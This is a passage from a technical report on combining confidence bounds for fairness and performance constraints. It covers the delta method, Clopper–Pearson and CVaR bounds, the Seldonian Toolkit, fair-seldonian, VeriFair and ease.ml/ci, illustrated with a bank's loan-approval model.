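Suppose two models each give an undesirable output in 10% of the same 1,000 cases, but exactly one of them does so in only 4% of cases. With a normal approximation and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the increase in the rate is 0.010 if the software bounds the paired differences, and 0.037 if it bounds each rate separately and combines the bounds. The separate method would need about 13 times as many cases to reach 0.010. With Hoeffding's inequality, the bounds are 0.077 and 0.086. Pairing helps less here because the inequality uses only the range of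 the differences and ignores that most of them are 0.

### Base variables with their own bounds

The propagation rules work with any valid interval at a leaf. UMass notes that users could supply base variables that have a confidence interval but no unbiased estimate.

For a positive rate, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, is tighter than Hoeffding's. Every case contributes a 1 or a 0, so the number of approvals follows a binomial distribution, which depends only on the true rate and the number of people. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses that distribution directly. Its lower end is the rate at which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one equals that end's share of δ, and its upper end is the rate at which the probability of a count at least as low equals the other share. The interval holds at any sample size.

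This interval is much narrower than Hoeffding's. With an error probability of 0.0125 for each end, the women's rate is at least 0.524 instead of 0.513, and the men's is at most 0.654 instead of 0.667. The guaranteed ratio rises from 0.770 to 0.801, so the bank's model just passes. The constraint string, the parse tree and the strength of the guarantee stay the same. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a paper on testing language models, still consider this interval too wide in practice and recommend the approximate Wilson interval instead.

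Other quantities need special bounds because they are not averages over a fixed set of cases. One is the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes. The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.CVaRSQeBaseNode* computes it over the largest 10% of a model's squared errors. An ordinary condition can't select these cases because the cutoff depends on the unknown distribution of errors.

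The node's bounds come from *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019). The upper bound uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of cases above any value exceeds the sample's share by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), for all values at once. For n = 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, that is 3.9 percentage points. The bound assumes the worst case, in which this extra 3.9% of cases all have the largest possible error. They make up 39% of the worst tenth, and the worst 6.1% of the sample make up the rest.

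The bound can be very loose. Suppose a model predicts grade averages between 0 and 4, so a squared error is at most 16. If the worst 10% of 1,000 squared errors average 3.0 and the worst 6.1% average 3.5, the upper bound is 0.387 × 16 + 0.613 × 3.5 = 8.3. With 10,000 cases and similar errors, the bound would be about 4.7.

Thomas and Learned-Miller proved that their lower bound is always tighter than the one Brown published in 2007, though in their conference slides they limit this claim to samples of more than three. Their upper bound may be looser than Brown's in some cases but was significantly tighter in most of their experiments. The proof does not cover constraints that limit a model's worst errors, because those constraints use the upper bound.

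A user can also limit this quantity with an ordinary average, because for any cutoff *v*, the average of the worst 10% is at most *v* plus ten times the average excess over *v*, counting cases below *v* as 0. The user can choose *v* from the candidate data and bound the average excess on the safety data. With Hoeffding's inequality, the best possible *v* gives the same bound as the node, so the node mainly saves the user from choosing *v*. A *t* interval for the average excess would be far narrower, but squared errors are often heavily skewed, which is when the normal approximation is least reliable.

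### The delta method

The delta method applies a normal approximation to the whole expression. It replaces the expression with a linear one that has the same value and slopes at the estimates, which is accurate if the estimates are close to the true values. The software then works in three steps:

1. Find the slope of the expression with respect to each base variable.
2. Estimate the variance of the expression by adding up slopeᵢ × slopeⱼ × covarianceᵢⱼ over all pairs of base variables, including each variable with itself.
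3. Take the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that variance, for a 95% interval.

For the ratio F/M with separate groups of women and men, the covariances between the groups are 0. The variance is then the one given in *Differentially private ratio statistics* (2025):

(F/M)² × ( 1/(n_F F) − 1/n_F + 1/(n_M M) − 1/n_M )

The bank's data give a standard error of 0.0338 and a lower bound of 0.903 − 1.96 × 0.0338 = 0.837. Ratios have skewed distributions, so statisticians often build the interval for the logarithm of the ratio and convert it back, as *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint* (2026) does for survival probabilities. For the bank, this method gives a lower bound of 0.839. Propagating normal-approximation intervals for the two rates gives a looser bound of 0.802.

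| Method | Lower bound on the ratio | People of each sex needed to pass | Guaranteed at any sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding intervals, propagated | 0.770 | about 1,750 | Yes |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals, propagated | 0.801 | about 980 | Yes |
| Normal intervals, propagated | 0.802 | about 960 | No |
| Hoeffding's inequality on the linear form | 0.814 | about 740 | Yes |
| Delta method | 0.839 | about 365 | No |

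Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the linear form gives a tighter bound than propagating normal intervals, although it assumes less. A normal interval for the linear form would need about 370 people of each sex. The delta method has little advantage over that interval, but it also works for expressions that have no linear form.

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, applied the delta method to the ratio of positive rates. They used four averages, which are the share of people in each group and the share who are both in that group and get the favorable outcome. The interval therefore accounts for group sizes that vary from sample to sample. On German credit data, they estimated a ratio of 0.77 between applicants of different origins, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87. Because the interval contains 0.8, they concluded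 that the data could not show discrimination. Under a behavioral constraint that requires evidence that the ratio is at least 0.8, a learner would reject the model based on the same interval.

Other researchers have derived approximate intervals for more measures. *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining* (2025) gives formulas that work for general performance measures and are faster than resampling. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) covers any data set fairness measure with a derivable influence function, which describes how much each case shifts the estimate.

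### What the delta method gives up

With the delta method, the failure probability approaches δ only as the sample grows. Bowyer and colleagues measured this error for a single rate by simulating tests of language models. With 100 questions per test, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Ratios are also a problem when a rate is 0, because the logarithm of 0 is infinite, so *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint* adjusts the formula at 0 and 1. Bootstrap intervals, which come from recomputing the statistic on resampled data, are erratic when the sample is small and the rate is close to 0 or 1. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding pseudo-counts, which pull the center of the interval toward 0.5.

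The method also needs the covariances between base variables. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, studied scores that combine a model's accuracy, explainability and robustness, all measured on the same test cases. They multiplied the scores of two models tested on the same 300 people, which had a correlation of 0.71. The 95% interval for the product ran from 0.787 to 0.867, and assuming independence would have made it 24% narrower. If two parts contribute equally to the variance, a correlation of ρ multiplies the width by √(1 + ρ) compared with assuming independence, or 1.31 here.

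In nine simulated settings, Sokolov and colleagues found that 95% bootstrap intervals that accounted for the dependence contained the true score 94% to 97% of the time. Intervals that ignored the dependence contained the true score between 80% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the correlations. Propagated bounds avoid this risk because they hold under any dependence.

Expressions with a minimum, maximum or absolute value have points where the slope is undefined, such as a tie between two components of a minimum. Sokolov and colleagues changed their test conditions until two components were tied, and the bootstrap interval came out 27% narrower than the delta interval for one model and 23% narrower for another. Neither method is reliable at a tie, so Sokolov and colleagues recommend looking at the intervals of the separate components instead.

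The delta method can make a learner unsafe. For the constraint `min(A, B) <= 0.1`, it uses only the slope of the lower estimate, so it gives that rate all of δ after looking at the safety data. If both true rates are slightly above 0.1, this can nearly double the failure probability, as also happens when the bank chooses its shares of δ after looking at the safety data. The bank's own constraints don't have this problem, because a model that breaks either limit is far from the points where the slope is undefined. For demographic parity, the absolute value has no slope where the gap is 0, and for the 80% rule, the minimum has none where the two rates are equal.

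### When to keep propagating

Propagation is still the sensible default for software that must accept any expression a user types. It needs no algebra from the user and no estimate of how the base variables depend on each other, which Giguere considers difficult to bound in practice. Software could automate much of the delta method by computing the slopes from a parse tree and the covariances from the safety data. But someone would still have to judge whether the sample is large enough and whether the expression is close to a tie, which the intended users usually can't do.

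A loose bound also matters less when data are plentiful. With 2,000 people of each sex and the same estimated rates, the bank's model passes the 80% rule even with propagated Hoeffding intervals. If labels are expensive or a group is small, a tighter method may be worth a statistician's time.

The two approaches can also be combined in one tree. In the equalized odds example with 250 people in each of four groups, propagating four separate rates gives a margin of 0.403. If a developer writes one node for the false-negative gap and another for the false-positive gap, each with a direct Hoeffding bound on the difference, the software propagates only two intervals and the margin falls to 0.265. Bounding the whole expression directly gives 0.187, but that requires a separate derivation for the sum of two absolute values. Developers can reuse the two gap nodes in other constraints that contain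 those gaps.

The bank has to choose a method before it sees the results on the safety data, for the same reason it has to fix the shares of δ in advance.

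## Which open-source software implements this for learning, and how do the versions differ?

To enforce its limit on the approval gap, the bank needs a parser, interval rules and a candidate search. At least three open-source packages provide some of these: the Seldonian Toolkit, fair-seldonian and Seldonian FairML.

None of the open-source versions produced the original results. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's tutorial on student grades, Thomas and colleagues ran their 2019 experiments on custom code that predates the Toolkit. In the same year, Metevier and colleagues published RobinHood, an algorithm for offline contextual bandits, where each record shows the result of the action taken but not of the alternatives. RobinHood's users could construct their own fairness definitions instead of choosing from a fixed set. UMass credits Giguere with the general interface, in which users type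 the constraint function *g* as an equation.

*Welcome to Seldonian FairML's documentation!* (Kanji, 2020) describes an independent implementation of the 2019 paper. Its reference section covers abstract classes, sample constraint functions and an optimizer, so users apparently write *g* as Python code. The Toolkit, which Hoag and colleagues presented in 2023, takes *g* as text.

### The three parts of the Seldonian Toolkit

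The first part is a browser interface that runs on the user's own computer. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation*, the user uploads a data file, names the sensitive columns and builds each constraint by dragging blocks into a row. The blocks represent measure functions, arithmetic operators, constants and the functions min, max, abs and exp. Clicking a measure function opens a menu of sensitive columns, so the user can change "PR" to "(PR | [M])" without typing. Five buttons fill in the fairness definitions from the experiment with Brazilian students, and the user can edit the result. The min and max blocks take exactly two arguments, so finding the largest of three rates requires putting one max inside another.

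The interface only saves a specification file, which someone has to run in Python to train a model. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's home page, future versions will let users train and evaluate models without programming.

The second part, the Seldonian Engine, parses the constraints, trains a candidate and runs the safety test. It can use any model with adjustable parameters, including neural networks written in PyTorch. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Changelog* also lists support for TensorFlow models, decision trees and random forests. For the trees and forests, the Engine tunes the leaf probabilities.

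The third part, the Experiments library, runs the learner many times on data sets of increasing size and draws three plots, showing the model's performance, the share of runs that returned a model and the share that violated the constraint. A bank could use the second plot to estimate how many past applicants it needs data on before training is likely to return a model. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Experiments documentation* lists ordinary methods for comparison, such as logistic regression, random forests and the algorithms from Microsoft's Fairlearn package.

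### One constraint from text to verdict

Suppose an analyst at the bank types `abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.2` and sets δ = 0.05. The analyst puts the applicants' records in a file containing only numbers, and uses a second file to name the columns and identify the label and the sensitive attributes. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's overview, users should supply all their data because the Engine splits it into candidate data and safety data.

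The Engine moves the limit to the left side, which gives *g*, and passes the string to Python's parser. It then converts Python's tree into its own nodes and checks that M and F are columns in the data. Giguere wrote two grammars for this job. Using Python's grammar saves that work, but it is also why the overview requires parentheses around every measure function with a condition. In Python, `|` binds more loosely than a minus sign, so `PR | [M] - PR | [F]` would mean `PR | ([M] - PR) | [F]`.

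The Engine gives each of the two rates a share of 0.025 and marks both ends of both intervals as required, four bounds in total. A specification object then holds the tree, the data, the model and settings such as the search method. Saving this object to disk produces the same kind of file as the browser interface.

Training starts with the candidate search, for which the Engine has two methods. One is a black-box search with a barrier, and the University of Massachusetts' *Candidate Selection* shows a simple version in code. A model predicted to pass the safety test gets its ordinary performance score. Any other model gets −100,000 minus the amounts by which its predicted upper bounds exceed 0. Every model predicted to pass therefore scores higher than every model predicted to fail, and models predicted to fail score higher the closer they are to passing.

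The other method is gradient descent on a Lagrangian, which is the model's loss plus a weighted sum of the predicted upper bounds. The software adjusts the weights during training, so the user doesn't have to know them in advance. When a constraint conflicts with the objective, plain gradient descent can swing back and forth across the boundary between passing and failing models, so the Engine uses Adam, a variant with momentum.

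Both methods always produce a candidate, even one that is unlikely to pass. The safety test then computes the four bounds from the safety data. For the bank's model, the upper bound on *g* is about −0.07, so the Engine returns "True" and the model's weights. If the bound had been above 0, the Engine would have returned "False" and the string "NSF", for No Solution Found. The analyst can also ask for the upper bounds, which show how close the model came to failing.

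### Which intervals the Engine uses

The −0.07 comes from Student's *t* intervals. With these intervals, the bank's model would also pass the 80% rule, which it failed with Hoeffding intervals, but the guarantee would be only approximate.

The Seldonian Toolkit's documentation is inconsistent about whether its guarantees are provable. Hoag and colleagues write that the Toolkit provably guarantees its requirements, and they give Hoeffding's inequality as an example of the bounds it uses. The Toolkit's tutorial on running the Engine calls the same kind of algorithm quasi-Seldonian because it uses Student's *t*. The *Coming soon* page lists Hoeffding's inequality first among the features planned for spring 2023, because it would allow "true Seldonian algorithms". The *Changelog* includes weighted importance sampling, another feature from that list, but no Hoeffding bound. A bank that needs a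 guarantee at any sample size will therefore probably need to write a custom base variable with its own bound.

### What the inflation factor does

The candidate search has to predict the result of the safety test without using the safety data. The University of Massachusetts code estimates *g* from the candidate data and calculates the interval's width using the size of the safety data. The Engine then multiplies the width of each base variable's interval by an inflation factor, which is 2 by default. The factor applies only during the search, so a bad choice can waste data or reduce accuracy but cannot make the learner unsafe.

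The bank's gap shows why the search needs to inflate the margin. With 1,000 people of each sex in the safety data, the propagated margin is about 0.07, so without inflation the search would accept an estimated gap of up to 0.13. A model at exactly that limit passes only if its gap in the safety data is also at most 0.13. This would happen about half the time if the candidate data gave the true gap, and less often if the search had picked a model that looked better than it was.

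With a factor of 2, the search accepts a gap of at most 0.06, which leaves a margin of 0.07. If the Engine puts 40% of the data into the candidate part, as it does in the tutorial, the difference between the two parts' estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.035. The margin is two standard deviations, so a model at the limit would pass about 98% of the time, ignoring overfitting.

Inflating the margin produces a worse model. In the Toolkit's tutorial, the learner minimizes its squared error but must keep it above 1.25. The margin on the safety data was about 0.117, so without inflation the search could have targeted an error of 1.37. Doubling the margin raised the minimum target to 1.48, and the chosen candidate had an error of 1.56.

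A factor of 2 can also rule out good models entirely. For example, a model might approve exactly 60% of men and 60% of women. In the safety test, 1,000 people of each sex would be enough to guarantee a ratio of 0.89, which satisfies the 80% rule. But the doubled intervals give a predicted ratio of 0.79, so the search treats the model as a violation. A model that approves both sexes at 65% would rank higher in the search, because the same error matters less in a ratio of larger rates, even though the 80% rule doesn't require more approvals. A lower factor would avoid this.

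Doubling the width of the *t* interval doesn't help if a model makes no errors of some rare kind on the candidate data, because the interval then has zero width.

Users can replace the 2 with another constant or set a separate factor for each bound, which means four factors for the bank's constraint. Separate factors make sense when a flexible model can overfit one base variable more than the others, for example the false-negative rate in a small group. The Seldonian Toolkit's reference page for parse trees gives two descriptions of the list of factors. The more detailed one has one factor per bound, and the other has one per base variable.

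### The modes of fair-seldonian

fair-seldonian is a smaller project for fairness constraints on classifiers. FairSeldonian, its home page, advertises support for any generic constraint and some extensions that tighten the bounds. The user chooses among the extensions on the command line, as in `python main.py base`. In *base* mode, the constraint limits the difference in true positives between two groups, and the software halves δ at every operation and doubles the Hoeffding half-width in the search.

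The *const* mode gives constants no share of δ, and *bound* merges the shares of a variable that appears more than once. The *mod* mode replaces the doubling. As *Variants* explains, it adds one half-width for the safety data to another for the candidate data. This is the same as an inflation factor of

1 + √( n_safety / n_candidate )

*mod* and *base* agree when the two parts are equal in size, because the factor is then 2. It is 2.2 with a 40/60 split between candidate and safety data, and 3 with the 20/80 split that Thomas and colleagues used for regression. By this reasoning, a constant factor of 2 allows too little for errors in the candidate estimate when candidate data are scarce. Engine users can apply the same formula by hand, but the Engine's reference page describes the constant as an integer, so 2.2 may have to be entered as a list.

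The *opt* mode combines all three changes. *Variants* reports no results for any of the modes, but their effect on the intervals can be calculated from the formulas. The table gives the half-width for each rate during the search, with 250 people of each sex in the candidate data, 1,000 of each in the safety data and δ = 0.05. It assumes that each mode except *opt* changes only one thing and that the software uses the size of each group, not of the whole data set.

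| Mode | Change from *base* | Demographic parity | 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *base* | None | 0.094 | 0.101 |
| *mod* | Separate half-width for the candidate data | 0.140 | 0.151 |
| *const* | No δ for constants | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| *bound* | One share for repeated variables | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| *opt* | All three | 0.129 | 0.129 |

With this split, *opt* gives wider intervals than *base*, because *mod* widens them more than the other two narrow them. This makes the search more cautious, which may well be right with only 250 people in each group. With an even split, the half-width under *opt* would be 0.086 for both constraints. Running the five modes on the same data would show whether these differences in width change how often the learner returns a model.

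The project also has a version of the Lagrangian search. Gradient descent cannot work with a classifier's yes-or-no output, so this version uses the predicted probability instead of the predicted label. Users who supply their own prediction function have to make the same change. They should not use the changed function in the safety test unless the deployed model also decides at random with those probabilities. For example, if a model gives every man a probability of 0.6 and every woman 0.4, the average probabilities differ by 0.2, but a bank that approves everyone above 0.5 would approve all the men and none of the women.

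### How the two packages compare

| | Seldonian Engine | fair-seldonian |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | + − * /, min, max, abs, exp; the code also has log and power | Advertised for any generic fairness constraint |
| Base variables | Classification rates, accuracy, regression errors, expected return | True positives in *base* mode |
| Constants | No share of δ | Half of δ at each operation, or none in *const* and *opt* |
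| Repeated variables | One interval | Separate intervals, or one in *bound* and *opt* |
| Intervals | Student's *t* by default | Hoeffding |
| Inflation in the search | Factor of 2, or one factor per bound | Factor of 2, or separate half-widths in *mod* and *opt* |
| Custom extensions | New measure functions, new base variables with their own bounds | User's own constraint and prediction function |
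| Newest release on record | 0.8.11, by January 2024 | 3.0.0, by July 2026 |

The first row includes a mismatch between the Engine's documentation and its code. The overview and the browser interface list only min, max, abs and exp, but the reference page for parse trees also documents methods for the logarithm and power of an interval. The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.operators* module lists which operators constraint strings may and may not use, so a user can check there whether a particular version accepts log.

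Using a logarithm wouldn't tighten the bound for the 80% rule, because subtracting the logarithms of two rates and propagating the intervals gives the same bound as dividing the rates. Using a power could tighten the bound on variance, whose formula subtracts the square of the mean error. If the mean error lies between −0.1 and 0.3, multiplying the interval by itself gives −0.03 to 0.09, while squaring it correctly gives 0 to 0.09, so the upper bound on the variance would be 0.03 lower.

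A new policy's expected return under an alternative reward is written `J_pi_new_[1]` in the *Changelog* but `J_pi_new_US_[1]` in the diabetes example, so a string copied from one page may fail in another version.

Errors in the code can matter more, because the proof of the guarantee assumes that the software computes the intervals correctly. The *Changelog* lists a fix for a bug that put the wrong data size into the confidence intervals in some unspecified edge cases. For example, if the software had used all 2,000 applicants for the women's rate when only 1,000 were women, the interval would have been 29% too narrow. Another bug, also fixed, was that the Experiments library did not clear the stored values of base variables before it evaluated *g* for the plot of violations, so the plot could have shown values from earlier data. The entry for this fix has no date or version number, so it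 is hard to tell which published plots came before it.

### Releases and users

piwheels' *seldonian-experiments* (2022), a release list for the Experiments library, starts on 21 July 2022 and has 22 versions up to 14 January 2024, the day of its last update. *Core library for Seldonian algorithms* puts the Engine at version 0.8.11 on 8 January 2024. By the numbering rule in PyPI's *Core library for Seldonian algorithms*, a version that starts with 0 is a pre-release, so neither library had reached a stable release by then. Both records end in January 2024. They show regular work up to that month but cannot settle whether anyone still maintained the Toolkit in 2026.

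fair-seldonian has more recent activity. In July 2026, pepy.tech's *fair-seldonian* counted 2,063 downloads across four versions, from 1.0.0 to 3.0.0. All of them fell within the latest quarter, so the package probably reached PyPI, the standard repository for Python packages, in 2026. But each version had between 488 and 552 downloads, and people usually install only the newest. Automated systems that copy or test every release probably account for most of the total.

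The known users of the Seldonian Toolkit are mostly students. Hoag and colleagues mention six groups of computer science graduate students at the University of Massachusetts who were applying it to different problems and reporting back. Its website also has an example by Yerawar, Reddy and Pimpalkhute, who were among the winners of a 2023 student competition. They used the Toolkit to predict whether students would pass an online course, under a fairness constraint.

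## How do tools for verifying, testing and monitoring models bound composed expressions?

The Seldonian packages train a model and test it once. But a bank might buy its classifier from a vendor, replace it every month, or want to keep checking it after deployment. Researchers in software verification and testing have built tools for these situations. These tools don't train models, but as with the Seldonian packages, users write inequalities over averages, and the software has to combine the errors and failure probabilities of the parts of each expression.

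### Sampling until the answer is clear

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, by Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, presents VeriFair, a tool that checks a finished classifier against a fairness specification. The user supplies the classifier and a population model, which is a program that generates random people. In one example, the program draws a job applicant's sex, college ranking and years of experience, giving men more experience on average. VeriFair can therefore generate as many cases as it needs, but the reliability of its verdict depends on how well the population model matches the real population.

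A specification can combine averages of yes-or-no quantities and constants using sums, products, negations and inverses. The user compares the result with 0 and can join several comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The language has no absolute value, but a limit of 0.2 on a gap can be written as two inequalities joined by "and".

Each part of the expression has an estimate E, an error ε and a failure probability. VeriFair combines the errors with these rules:

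- For a sum, the error is ε + ε′.
- For a product, it is |E|ε′ + |E′|ε + εε′.
- For an inverse, it is ε / (|E|(|E| − ε)).
- A comparison X ≥ 0 is true if E − ε ≥ 0 and false if E + ε < 0. Otherwise VeriFair draws no conclusion yet.

Every operation on two parts adds their failure probabilities. VeriFair therefore counts the averages in the specification, including repeats, and gives each an equal share of δ.

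VeriFair's rules are loose for ratios because they use the same error above and below the estimate. With the bank's Hoeffding intervals, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be as high as 1.059, which is 0.155 above the estimate of 0.903. The rules allow the same error below the estimate, so they guarantee only that the ratio is at least 0.748. Tracking the upper and lower ends of the interval separately guarantees at least 0.770.

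Hoeffding's inequality requires a sample size that doesn't depend on the results. VeriFair can't choose one in advance, because a model close to the limit needs far more cases than a model far from it. Instead, it draws a case, recomputes the bounds and stops once it can answer true or false. With ordinary intervals, every new case would bring another chance of a wrong answer. VeriFair uses an inequality that holds whenever the sampling stops:

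ε = √( (0.6 ln(1 + ln n / ln 1.1) + (5/9) ln(24/δ)) / n )

For 1,000 cases and a share of 0.025, this gives a margin of 0.080, compared with 0.047 from Hoeffding's inequality. The bank's limit on the gap contains four averages when written as two inequalities, so each gets a share of 0.0125. If the estimates stayed at 0.62 and 0.56, VeriFair would confirm the limit after about 1,400 people of each sex, compared with 450 for a single check.

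Since VeriFair generates these people itself, the extra cases take only computing time. Bastani and colleagues tested it on 39 small problems from FairSquare, an earlier tool that computes the probabilities by numerical integration. They set δ to 10⁻¹⁰ and required a ratio of at least 0.85. VeriFair was faster on 30 problems and finished each of them within 200 seconds, while FairSquare exceeded the 900-second limit on four. FairSquare's guarantee is stronger, because it never returns a wrong answer.

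A larger test used a neural network that recognizes drawings of dogs and another that generates such drawings, with 16 million parameters in total. The specification required the first network to recognize dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as dogs drawn by Americans. The true ratio was about 0.59, and VeriFair rejected the network after 28,000 samples and about 10 minutes. At δ = 10⁻⁵, VeriFair needed half as many samples.

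The time depends much more on how far the true value is from the limit. When the researchers lowered the required ratio to 0.60, VeriFair took 84 hours to answer. At 0.59, they stopped it after 96 hours without an answer. If the true value is exactly at the limit, the sampling may never end.

### Checking a classifier while it makes decisions

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Programming*, attach the specification to the Python function that makes the decisions:

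```
@spec(pr(r|s) / pr(r|¬s) > 0.8)
def f(x, s):
```

Here *r* is the decision and *s* marks members of a minority. Each time the program calls the function, the software updates its running totals, recomputes the intervals and evaluates the specification. If it finds a violation with at least the confidence the developer chose, it stops the program and reports the problem.

The language allows the four arithmetic operations on expected values, comparisons with constants, and the connectives "and" and "or". An expected value can range over pairs of people, so a developer can limit how often two similar applicants get different decisions. For these specifications, the software has to store all past decisions and compare each new one with them. That took about 0.015 seconds with 10,000 stored decisions and 0.6 seconds with a million.

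To combine two estimates, the software tries all four combinations of their interval endpoints and takes the largest deviation from the combined estimate as the new error. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky give the example of 10 ± 4 divided by 20 ± 4. The largest deviation comes from 14/16 = 0.875, so the result is 0.5 ± 0.375. As in VeriFair, using the same error on both sides makes the interval too wide on one of them. The ratio can't be below 6/24 = 0.25, but the interval extends down to 0.125, so the software couldn't confirm that the ratio is at least 0.2.

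When an interval contains the limit, the comparison is "unknown". The paper's rule for unknown values appears to contain a mistake, because it makes "unknown and true" false when it should be unknown. Suppose a specification requires a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, and the interval runs from 0.85 to 1.25. The ratio meets the lower limit, but whether it meets the upper limit is unknown, so a program that followed the rule would report a violation without evidence.

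The software tests the specification after every decision, so Albarghouthi and Vinitsky apply the union bound over all the tests, including future ones. The failure probabilities must shrink fast enough that their infinite sum stays within δ; for example, test *n* could get a share proportional to 1/n². They also use a version of Hoeffding's inequality that covers pairs, which makes the intervals for an ordinary rate twice as wide as necessary. They acknowledge that tighter intervals exist.

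They tried the method on classifiers that predict whether a person has a high income, using simulated people and a confidence threshold of 85%. One specification required that qualified women receive the favorable prediction at least 0.9 times as often as qualified men. The actual ratio was about 0.7, and the software reported a violation after about 8,000 decisions. When they altered the classifier to lower the ratio to 0.6, it took about 3,800 decisions.

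A second specification allowed at most 5% of similar pairs to get different predictions. The actual share was about 45%, but the software still needed about 5,000 decisions, probably because it estimates this share as a ratio of two averages, which compounds their errors. For ordinary conditional rates, it avoids the ratio by averaging only over the people who meet the condition.

### Computing how many labels a test needs

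Software teams use continuous integration, in which a server automatically tests every change to the code. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, extend it to models. Their conditions use three variables: the new model's accuracy *n*, the old model's accuracy *o*, and the share *d* of predictions that differ between them. The user can add and subtract these variables, multiply them by constants and join comparisons with "and". Division isn't allowed. A typical condition is

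`n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01 /\ d < 0.1 +/- 0.01`

The new model must be two points more accurate than the old one and change at most 10% of its predictions. The number after `+/-` is the error the user will tolerate.

The Seldonian learner takes a data set and computes an error, but ease.ml/ci takes a tolerated error and computes the number of labeled examples. For a single variable with values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). A longer condition needs rules for dividing both ε and δ:

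1. With *k* comparisons, each gets δ/*k*.
2. A sum or difference gives half its δ to each side. It also divides ε between them, and the software looks for the division that needs the fewest labels.
3. A variable with a coefficient *c* has to be accurate to ε/*c*.

For example, suppose a condition requires `n - 1.1 * o` to exceed a limit, with a tolerance of 0.01, and also limits *d*. The accuracies *n* and *o* are measured on the same test set, so the set must be large enough for whichever needs more labels. The required size is smallest when both need the same number, which happens when the tolerance is split into 0.0048 for *n* and 0.0052 for `1.1 * o`. At δ = 0.0001, one test then takes about 234,000 labels, compared with about 256,000 if the tolerance is split equally.

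The table shows how many labels Renggli and colleagues calculate are needed to test 32 successive models at δ = 0.0001. They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels reasonable because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day.

| Condition | Tolerance | Developer sees no results | Developer sees every result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* above a limit | 0.05 | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| *n* above a limit | 0.01 | 63,381 | 156,956 |
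| *n* − *o* above a limit | 0.05 | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| *n* − *o* above a limit | 0.01 | 267,385 | 641,684 |

Estimating the difference between two accuracies takes about four times as many labels as estimating one accuracy, because each must be estimated to within half the tolerance. Bounding the per-example difference directly with Hoeffding's inequality would save only about 5% of the labels, since that difference ranges from −1 to 1.

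Successive models usually agree, which reduces the number of labels needed by a larger amount. If they differ on at most 10% of predictions, the difference in correctness is 0 for at least 90% of the examples, so its variance is small, and Bennett's inequality uses this variance to give a tighter bound. The software first checks, without labels, that *d* is at most 10%. It then needs about 29,000 labels instead of 267,000 for a tolerance of 0.01.

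This also helps in the earlier example of two models tested on the same 1,000 cases, where in 4% of cases exactly one model gave an undesirable output. Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper bound of 0.077 on the increase, and the normal approximation gave 0.010. If the bank knows that the models differ in at most 4% of cases, Bennett's inequality gives 0.016, a bound that holds at any sample size.

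The software can further reduce the number of labels by requesting them only where the two models disagree, because elsewhere they are both right or both wrong. Renggli and colleagues calculate 2,188 labels for each new model, but their formula uses the whole δ for each test. Dividing δ among 32 models would raise the number to about 2,900.

They tried the system on eight versions of a model that classifies emotions in text, which a team had submitted to a competition. The organizers later published 5,509 labeled test examples. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 to compare successive versions with a tolerance of 0.02 and δ = 0.002. Because no two versions differed on more than 10% of predictions, the 5,509 examples were enough. The system chose the second-to-last version, which also did better on the test data than the last one.

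### One estimator for the whole expression

*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) treats a decision system as a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. For a bank, the chain moves from a new applicant to the applicant's group, then to approval or refusal, and, after an approval, to repayment or default. The monitor receives the states but not the probabilities.

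The user writes expressions over these probabilities with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Demographic parity is the probability of moving from one group to approval, minus the same probability for the other group. Equal opportunity is harder, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Henzinger and colleagues use Bayes' rule to replace the missing rate:

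P(approved | would repay) = P(repays | approved) × P(approved) / P(would repay)

All the probabilities are for one group. The bank can observe the first two on the right-hand side, but the formula treats the last as a known constant, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors in its value.

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky bound each expected value separately. Henzinger and colleagues instead build a single statistic whose expected value is the whole expression:

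1. For each probability, the monitor records a 1 or a 0 every time the chain visits the starting state, depending on whether the chain moves to the state in question.
2. The monitor takes one record for each probability and applies the expression to them. For the gap between men and women, it subtracts a woman's record from a man's.
3. It averages these results and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average, with the whole δ.

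The monitor can estimate a product of probabilities by multiplying their records, because the expected value of a product of independent records is the product of their expected values. If two probabilities start from the same state, the monitor takes their records from different visits to that state to keep them independent. The same rule doesn't hold for division, so the monitor rewrites the expression as a + b/c, bounds each of the three parts with error probability δ/3 and combines the intervals.

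Henzinger and colleagues compare the two approaches on sums of probabilities at δ = 0.05. They report that theirs is always at least as accurate and that its advantage grows with the number of terms. By Hoeffding's inequality, however, the advantage comes only from not splitting δ among the terms, which narrows the interval by a factor of 1.09 for two terms and 1.27 for ten. The sum of ten records has ten times the range of one, so the errors still add up across terms, as they do with the box.

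For the bank's gap, this estimator amounts to pairing men with women, which is only slightly better than using separate intervals and much worse than bounding the difference directly.

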